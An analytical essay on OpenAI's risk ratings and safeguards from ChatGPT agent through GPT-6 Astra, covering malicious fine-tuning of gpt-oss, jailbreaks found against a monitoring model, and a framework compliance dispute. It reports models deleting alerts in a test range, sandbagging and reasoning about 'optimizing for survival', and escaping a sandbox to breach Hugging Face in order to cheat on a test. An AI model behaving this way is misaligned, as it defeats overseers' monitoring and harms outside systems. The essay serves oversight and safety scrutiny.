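OpenAI wrote that it acted "in accord with the SAG recommendation to treat this release as High capability", and that the internal Safeguards Report "informed SAG's finding that these safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risks". This was the first card to record SAG's view of safeguards that the framework required.

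Neither passage mentions OpenAI Leadership. The card says only "we have decided to treat this launch as High", although the framework leaves the final decision to Leadership. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that in High launches the SAG advises leadership on "whether it's safe to move forward", and that the board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the company's general approach to biological risk. The card does not say whether the committee reviewed the agent itself, who approved the release, or whether anyone on the SAG disagreed.

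### Caution or an unanswered question?

In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran praised the rating as the kind of precaution new technologies need. She advises the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic threats. Transformer reported that Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said releasing the agent without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

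Precaution was the right basis for the launch decision. Wrongly treating a model as High annoys some biologists and costs OpenAI money for monitoring, while wrongly treating one as safe could contribute to many deaths. Directly testing whether a model can help a novice make a weapon would also be dangerous, and OpenAI had said in June that it would not wait for an attack before deciding what protections were enough.

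But the same reasoning applied to o3. In *ChatGPT Agent*, Stein-Perlman noted that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI had never explained why this didn't amount to meaningful help for novices. ChatGPT agent did no better than o3 in virology. It was better at searching, which may justify the different rating, but OpenAI didn't say which result led to it. Any delay in assigning the High rating did limited harm, because OpenAI had already put early versions of the same safeguards on o3 while still rating it below High.

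Leaving open whether a model meets the High threshold makes it harder to judge its safeguards. The SAG must take a model's level of capability into account when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Safeguards that let through a small share of harmful answers might be acceptable for a model that barely helps novices but not for one that reliably guides them through the work. "Treated as High" covers both, as well as a model that doesn't meet the threshold at all. Once the safeguards are in place, the company also has less reason to fund the slow laboratory studies that could tell these cases apart.

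OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was investing in studies in which novices would attempt harmless laboratory tasks with a model's help. It reported no such studies for ChatGPT agent. In 2026, OpenAI was still "treating" a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as High in biology.

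## gpt-oss and the review before releasing model weights

Most of the safeguards on ChatGPT agent work only because OpenAI runs the model on its own computers. On August 5, 2025, nineteen days after launching the agent, the company released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two text-only reasoning models that other people can run on their own computers. Both are open-weight models, meaning OpenAI published the billions of numbers that determine how they behave. Anyone may download, modify and redistribute them. The larger model fits on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller one needs only 16 GB of memory.

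OpenAI had planned the release for July, but Sam Altman postponed it to allow more safety tests, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, also said that the model "can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder (2025).

### Why only capability counts

A company that hosts its own model can update the filters, watch for abuse, close accounts or switch the model off. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the company loses all these options once people have copies of the weights. The copies keep the model's trained refusals, but users can remove those with further training. Transformer, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, counted thousands of "uncensored" versions of open models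 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

OpenAI accepted all this in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build systems around the models and decide how to protect those systems.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, which should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse. It also cut its use of several biology datasets by about half, but that cut made little visible difference. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made the same cut.

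The SAG's main remaining question was how capable a malicious user could make the model. A High rating would have been very hard to reconcile with the release, since the framework requires OpenAI to protect High models from theft, and anyone can download released weights.

### Training the model to be dangerous

OpenAI first ran its usual automated tests on the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which stayed below the indicative thresholds for High in all three tracked categories. That might have settled the rating for a model OpenAI hosted, but for this one it also built a deliberately dangerous version, a step its 2025 framework mentions only in connection with releasing weights.

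OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one.

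The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general abilities. It then trained one version to search the web and answer biology questions, and another to solve hacking challenges. It did not train a version for AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold in that category and the researchers doubted that a little more training would change that.

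They compared the results with those of o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the consensus (80%) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
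| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Below the median expert (42%) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | Above an approximate expert score of 20% | Worse | Too close to call |
| TroubleshootingBench | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

On the long questions the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, as the protected version of GPT-4.5 had.

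For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, scientists wrote down procedures they had used in their own laboratories, changed any published ones so that the answers weren't online, and described what would go wrong after a particular mistake. The model had to find the mistake. OpenAI published its indicative threshold for this test, the 36.4% in the table, which it had not done for any of the biology tests in o3's card.

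SecureBio ran four further biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek with web access. But when SecureBio gave the model longer practical tasks and attacked it by hand, it found o3 more reliable and thorough.

The hacking version improved very little. On professional capture-the-flag challenges it came within three percentage points of o3, and its gain over the unmodified model was within the margin of error. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without help. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on ideas that were working, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws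 might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live network they would probably attract attention.

These are good tests by the standards of the earlier cards, but they don't establish a worst case. The researchers listed several ways they might have fallen short, including small training sets, simple software around the model and the possibility of adding back the biology documents they had filtered out. Attackers can also keep trying for years, with better methods than anyone had in 2025.

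### What the SAG concluded

OpenAI wrote that the SAG reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability" in either category, even after fine-tuning with the company's best training methods. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had not firmly concluded whether ChatGPT agent reached High capability.

For hacking, the conclusion is easy to accept. For biology, it depends heavily on the comparison with o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so a model that did no better was also below High. But OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High even though it was only a little better than o3, mostly at searching. The fine-tuned gpt-oss had also had extra training in web search. The published biology comparisons do not include ChatGPT agent, so readers can't see how far below it gpt-oss was.

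OpenAI also had much more to lose by being cautious with gpt-oss than with ChatGPT agent, because treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant keeping the weights private. That is a reason to want the threshold in writing, though it isn't evidence that the SAG got the rating wrong.

OpenAI did not say in the card whether the group recommended the release or who approved it. Wallace and colleagues wrote only that their results contributed to the decision.

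### Eleven of 22 recommendations

Unusually, OpenAI asked outside reviewers METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticize its fine-tuning method before the release. The reviewers read a draft of the paper, private details of the training data and results from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. According to METR (2025), its recommendations also went to the Safety Advisory Group.

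OpenAI described the changes it made in an appendix and gave reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations. These are some of the entries:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are sound | Adopted: confirmed that the model never refused, and added a similar test whose answers weren't online |
| Train on data more like ProtocolQA | Adopted |
| Separate refusals from genuine failures | Adopted |
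| State what a poorly funded attacker could do | Adopted, with cost estimates left for later |
| Let the model pick the best of several attempts in every test | Rejected: OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from the rest |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High | Rejected: it is an imperfect test, but dropping it would leave a major gap |
| Measure how much an open model adds by answering what closed models refuse | Rejected: closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions that most of the tests use |

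An outsider can argue with these reasons, which was rarely possible with earlier cards. The decision to keep ProtocolQA matters most. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Without that test, OpenAI would have found it harder to explain why o3, and any model close to it, was below High. OpenAI had a fair scientific reason to keep the test, since fixing failed experiments is a large part of laboratory work, but keeping it also served the company's interests. TroubleshootingBench supports OpenAI's case because it measures a similar skill and all the models fell short on it too.

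The appendix does not list the eight less urgent recommendations that OpenAI turned down, though OpenAI did tell METR why it rejected the ones METR had made. METR and OpenAI also disagree about one entry, METR's urgent request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI listed it as done, writing that it had "clarified the preparedness criteria", but METR considered it only partly addressed because OpenAI had not published which expert scores a model would have to beat. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

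METR is right about this. The 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench is a threshold for a single test, and OpenAI has not explained which tests, or how many, a model must pass before the SAG rates it High. Setting thresholds in advance is good practice, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that it didn't change them later.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, dealt with its tests or its methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and the published paper, though it said its conclusions had not changed.

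### The argument from existing open models

OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most of the tests at least one other open model already scored at or near its level. This argument is based on marginal risk, the difference a release makes compared with some baseline. If an attacker can already download an equally helpful model, releasing another adds little risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly considers safety frameworks most useful for models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

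The evidence for a small difference is fairly good. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. They still conceded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability. Zhang put gpt-oss only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's best closed model on the tacit-knowledge test, but did not specify which version of gpt-oss.

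But similar scores don't guarantee similar risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argued in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that if a company relaxes its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones, misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from combining the two. The same conditions matter for open weights, since OpenAI is famous and a model that runs on one processor may be easier to use than a larger one with the same score. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had compared only test scores, not other factors such as how easy each model was to run or fine-tune.

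The more serious objection is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose each developer will publish a model that scores no more than three points above the best open model. Five such releases could raise the best score by 15 points. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that small marginal risks could keep adding up and lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. Williams and colleagues compared the process to slowly heating the water around a frog.

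The baseline for judging gpt-oss changed during its review. OpenAI first compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI's follow-up tests showed that they were competitive with it. Within weeks, these two releases by other companies had strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss. After gpt-oss came out on August 5, other developers could use it as a baseline in the same way.

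The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* rejects this reasoning altogether. It compares the reasoning to the excuse that everyone else is doing it, and argues that developers should coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks. That is a fair criticism of an industry with no agreed limit, but it is less persuasive against a single release, because the Chinese models were already public and would have stayed public even if OpenAI had kept its own weights private.

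A fixed limit would stop the baseline from drifting upward. On paper, OpenAI has such a limit in its High threshold for biology, which uses a 2021 baseline. Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers must consider absolute as well as marginal risk, or a series of modest releases could carry open models to High or Critical. For gpt-oss, OpenAI could argue both that the model was below High and that it added little risk. Only the first argument protects against drift, and it depends on criteria that OpenAI has kept private.

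OpenAI may not be able to use both arguments for long. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that safe releases would then need new techniques, such as making models resist harmful fine-tuning. If a rival published a High model first, marginal risk would be OpenAI's only remaining argument for publishing one too. The framework's clause on rivals allows that kind of reasoning, but it also requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which is hard with weights that anyone can retrain.

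## GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol and the High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI predicted a High rating in cybersecurity before it gave one. On November 18, 2025, it launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for its coding agent Codex. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) described the model as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High, and said OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". A month later, the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, repeated the forecast word for word. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity, more than six months after doing the same for ChatGPT agent in biology.

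### Two models just below High

The High threshold covers models that automate either whole hacking operations or the discovery and use of valuable vulnerabilities. To make this threshold measurable, OpenAI studied past attacks that had caused severe harm in one of these ways. It concluded that they had all required the same three skills, and it chose a test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | Main weakness, according to OpenAI |
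|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Isolated skills and scripted attack paths |
| Carrying out a whole attack toward a goal | Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks | No hardened target with defenders who might interrupt |
| Working consistently enough to scale up or avoid notice | CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications | Nothing but web applications |

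A model has to pass all three tests before OpenAI will consider it High in cybersecurity, but passing them doesn't prove that it is High. OpenAI set a threshold for each test but didn't give the figures in the text.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better than its predecessors on OpenAI's own tests, largely because of compaction, a technique that lets a model continue a task coherently after its working memory fills up. In tests by the security firm Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, it solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, fewer than the older GPT-5, which had solved 11 medium and 1 hard. Irregular hadn't made full use of compaction, so its results may understate the newer model's ability.

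The SAG concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not meet the criteria and recommended against classifying it as High. OpenAI then went further than in earlier cards and listed other advice the group had given to company leaders:

- make the hacking tests harder;
- invest in cybersecurity safeguards faster;
- keep checking that outside testers get the best out of the models;
- consider whether models could cause severe harm by routes other than the two in the framework.

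The last item suggests that the SAG had doubts about the threshold it was applying. OpenAI did make the tests harder, adding new Cyber Range scenarios in December and February.

OpenAI wrote that a review by the SAG "and OpenAI leadership" had "determined" that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for a High rating. Earlier cards had usually attributed such findings to the SAG alone. The wording suggests that executives took part in the rating as well as the launch decision, though OpenAI didn't describe how they and the SAG divided the work.

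### How GPT-5.3-Codex crossed the line

The new model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), although it had hardly improved on two of them.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Same as GPT-5.3-Codex | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, 15 scenarios | 8 solved (53%) | 12 solved (80%) |

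OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the difference of three percentage points amounts to about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI called the two results comparable, yet in December it had written that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of the threshold on this test. If the threshold stayed the same, it lies somewhere between the 87% that failed and the 90% that passed. Some model will always land close to a threshold, but with a gap this small, OpenAI could hardly have been confident that GPT-5.2-Codex was below High on consistency.

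The Cyber Range results are better evidence of a real change. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of it, figure out how it worked and use a flaw in it to take control of the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without them. It was also the first model that could reliably control a hacked computer over an unstable connection, which takes a lot of trial and error.

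GPT-5.3-Codex also found flaws in the tests. One scenario temporarily locks out an attacker who sets off too many alarms. The model set them off, then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alarm system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI called this approach realistic but unintended, and fixed the flaw. The model then kept trying similar tricks and failed the scenario. Real attackers do delete alerts, so the original exploit is probably stronger evidence of the model's ability than an ordinary pass would be.

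A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts, so GPT-5.3-Codex's 80% pass rate doesn't measure how often it would succeed on a single attempt.

Irregular's results were mixed again. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, against 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but scored about the same at finding vulnerabilities (72% against 75%) and avoiding detection (53% against 52%). GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that had not passed all of OpenAI's thresholds, equaled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three areas, although Irregular ran the older models with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. That counts against a High rating, because a model that automates whole operations should be able to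 solve at least some of these challenges.

OpenAI made the same kind of precautionary decision for GPT-5.3-Codex as it had for ChatGPT agent. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High but could not rule it out. Its reasoning was easier to follow this time because it named the tests that had led to the decision. Sam Altman left out the uncertainty when he posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

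### Safeguards for skills that defenders need

OpenAI had trained its models to refuse detailed help with dangerous biology, which somewhat hindered a fairly small number of researchers. The same approach would work badly in cybersecurity, where professionals break into systems to fix them. OpenAI therefore sorted requests into three categories by how close they come to causing damage. Low-risk dual use covers educational and plainly legitimate work. High-risk dual use includes complex exploits, large-scale scanning and automated searches for vulnerabilities. Harmful actions include stealing passwords or data and deploying malware on other people's systems.

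OpenAI prohibits harmful actions and loosely restricts high-risk dual use. Anyone with an account gets the advanced capabilities by default, and only frequent users of them have to verify their identity, through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI may send risky requests to a weaker model. It also tracks each account's behavior over time and can limit or ban the user.

OpenAI also built a two-stage monitor like ChatGPT agent's. On a deliberately difficult test set, the monitor's reasoning model caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous answers, but only about a quarter of the answers it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that sorting through so many false alarms could delay reviewers in detecting real attackers.

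Human testers then spent 3,526 hours attacking the reasoning model, which OpenAI had connected to earlier versions of its models. They found 6 universal jailbreaks that worked on every sample request and 14 that worked on most of them. They also documented 132 cases in which the reasoning model failed to block something it should have. OpenAI judged the jailbreaks "not blocking" and decided to fix them later. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. The jailbreak was a single message, and with up to 200 tries per request, it worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests.

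These results weaken OpenAI's argument that the safeguards were sufficient. That argument was much the same as the one for ChatGPT agent, and it began with the claim that new universal jailbreaks would be hard to find. OpenAI had fixed all seven of the institute's attacks before it published the ChatGPT agent card in July 2025, but in February 2026 it launched with known jailbreaks unfixed.

OpenAI's better argument is that its threat model concerns long campaigns against major targets, not single break-ins, so an attacker would have to get past the monitor repeatedly without losing the account. That makes account tracking the most important layer, but OpenAI reported no test of how quickly it would catch a patient attacker. OpenAI listed among the remaining risks banned users who return under new identities and attackers who split a campaign into harmless-looking steps.

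The SAG found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". OpenAI had used the same sentence in July 2025. It evidently reused other text too, because the passage on protecting GPT-5.3-Codex from theft refers to the "model weights used to power ChatGPT agent". OpenAI didn't say who approved the launch.

### High becomes the normal rating

After February, OpenAI extended the High safeguards from a specialist coding model to its main products.

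| Launch | Cybersecurity | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Treated as High | First use of the safeguards |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | High safeguards applied | First general-purpose model to have them, in ChatGPT and for outside developers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, June 2026 preview | Treated as High | Stronger protection against sensitive requests and repeated misuse; safeguards adapted to each model |
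| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August 2026 versions | Treated as High | Same safeguards as the earlier GPT-5.6 models |

OpenAI wrote that its safeguards for GPT-5.4 Thinking built on those for GPT-5.3-Codex. Before releasing the next model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI had testers look specifically for advanced hacking and biology skills, and it collected feedback from nearly 200 early partners.

GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, with Sol the largest and Luna the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as High, so even Luna came with safeguards that the company's best coding model had not needed in December. OpenAI called the three models "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability" but wrote that they did not reach Critical, the framework's highest level. The rating alone does not show this increase, because High covers both models barely over its threshold and models approaching Critical.

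The US government influenced this launch more visibly than earlier ones. OpenAI showed officials the models and its plans in advance. At their request, the company first released the models to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* dates this preview to June 26. The company planned a general release within weeks. In August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna to replace GPT-5.5 Instant, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions.

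### Did the framework require more?

Cybersecurity is the only category where a High rating also calls for safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside OpenAI. The company launched GPT-5.3-Codex without a Safeguards Report on this risk.

OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for signs of misbehavior for five months. But the monitoring examined actions only after the model had taken them, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could not prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report would require. In a note at the end of the same passage, OpenAI said it thought no such report was necessary because it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

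Five days after the launch, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules.

Both sides rely on the same row of the framework's table, which describes the risks of a High model in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. The list of safeguards supports the Midas Project, because it includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" with no condition about autonomy. OpenAI has support in the description of risks, where the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" introduce the danger that models could get around the company's monitoring. One can argue that a safeguard against a risk should apply only where that risk exists.

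Another part of the framework makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. As a possible response to long-range autonomy, OpenAI listed a safeguards report on misalignment for a model rated High in any tracked category. That already covers an autonomous model rated High in cybersecurity, so on OpenAI's reading the separate cybersecurity requirement would add little beyond making the report compulsory. The requirement has an obvious purpose on the Midas Project's reading, because a model skilled at hacking is unusually well placed to break out of the systems that contain it.

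Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, who gives the Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. But Zach Stein-Perlman had noticed the ambiguity before this launch. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published when the policy came out in April 2025, he wrote that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear". He thought they probably applied to any High model, which seems the better reading, though not the only possible one.

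### The missing test of autonomy

Both readings depend on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act alone, so the choice between them matters less than it seems. Even if the framework required safeguards against misalignment, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that the model could not carry out the harm autonomously. The framework suggests tests of long-range autonomy as evidence of this.

OpenAI had no robust tests of that kind and wrote in the card that it had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in these tests and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked these capabilities, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the world's top scores on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

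Some of the evidence in OpenAI's own card also points the other way:

- OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.
- Apollo Research gave it 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, against 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and found that it outperformed human experts.

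In short tests in a simple simulation, Apollo found that the model rarely deceived anyone. But the model sometimes deliberately did badly on tests, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo warned that the model's growing abilities might weaken safety arguments based on what a model can't do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these.

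OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model could automate attacks from start to finish. That ability overlaps heavily with long-range autonomy (the framework's example of such autonomy is a cyberattack), so a company that can't rule out the ability to automate attacks will struggle to rule out long-range autonomy. Yet for autonomy, OpenAI took a lack of evidence as a reason not to require safeguards. If it had applied the same precaution to both, it would have written the report, or at least delayed large-scale internal use until it had a better test.

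### Why the wording became a legal matter

Until 2026, a dispute like this could harm only OpenAI's reputation. That January, California's SB 53 took effect. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Nolan reported that the law also forbids them to make misleading statements about their compliance.

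The law lets companies decide most of what goes into their safety plans. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because a developer can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. OpenAI could have amended the disputed line before the launch, and the Midas Project argued that it should have done so even if the rule was unclear. Instead, OpenAI put its interpretation in the system card and promised to clarify the framework later.

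The ban on misleading statements could also matter. OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards". If those safeguards included the ones for misalignment, the statement was wrong. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

The financial stakes are small. Gallagher put the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and OpenAI's value at $730 billion. She also pointed out that Anthropic had published a separate, much vaguer document to satisfy the law, leaving its more detailed policy voluntary. That suggests an unwelcome side effect of SB 53. Companies can be penalized for breaking promises in a legally binding framework, so they have a reason to make fewer specific ones.

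California's Attorney General would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation. Gallagher complained that no independent body could settle such a dispute before a model is released, which in practice left OpenAI to interpret its own rule. OpenAI kept a section on misalignment and internal deployment in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card.

The issue returned in July 2026, after OpenAI models were involved in a hack of Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had apparently been looking for information to help them cheat on an internal test, and that OpenAI staff later revealed the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement. Some experts told Fortune they doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for internal use, which the Midas Project had found missing in February. By late August, OpenAI had paused some internal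 work on its next model, Astra, which it said had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

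## GPT-6 Astra and the first Critical rating

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It was the company's most capable public model and the first it had rated Critical in any category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the model as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

A Critical rating requires safeguards while a model is still in development, so the decisions about Astra began weeks before its release. They followed a security breach in July that involved other OpenAI models.

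### From the Hugging Face breach to the launch

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models under test break into Hugging Face. OpenAI later pauses some training for two weeks. |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a Critical rating for Astra. |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses the training pause and promises changes to the framework. |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back. |
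| September 1 | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating and calls its safeguards sufficient for release. |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra and publishes the system card. |

The July breach happened while OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could hack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the models escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and got into Hugging Face's systems. They had been working on hard problems from ExploitGym, a public hacking benchmark.

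Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. The Preparedness Framework similarly assigns safeguards according to how capable the company thinks a model is.

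After the breach, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until it had a safer way to allow this. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

After receiving Astra's test results, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It also said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

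OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on August 18. It disclosed the two-week pause and estimated that the new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that day that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, but OpenAI's post cited only preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to reconcile with the post, which names the breach as one of two developments behind the slowdown.

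OpenAI was also disputing a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The company said the team still existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It also wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release.

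The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI never announced a complete halt for Astra. It paused some work, continued smaller training runs under stricter controls, and restarted the large run four days before it confirmed the rating. This may technically comply with the rule, because OpenAI did not publicly call Astra Critical until it also considered the safeguards sufficient. But it was less cautious than OpenAI's practice at the High level, where the company had treated models as having a capability if it could not rule that capability out. If OpenAI had followed that practice on August 7, it would have stopped all further development until it had specified the safeguards.

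### The promised new framework

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not. The framework therefore listed no safeguards for a Critical model, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had no published standard for judging them. OpenAI first set out what these safeguards had to cover in the September 1 post, where it also declared that Astra's were good enough.

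OpenAI had written on August 18 that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the whole document. Constantin wrote that OpenAI considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was now building.

No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026. The latest one available is still OpenAI's version 2, from April 2025. Two other documents could be mistaken for the rewrite:

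- In May, before the breach, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI wrote there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.
- On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release. That is the ground the new framework is supposed to cover, but the document is an explanation of current practice.

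### What OpenAI's hacking tests showed

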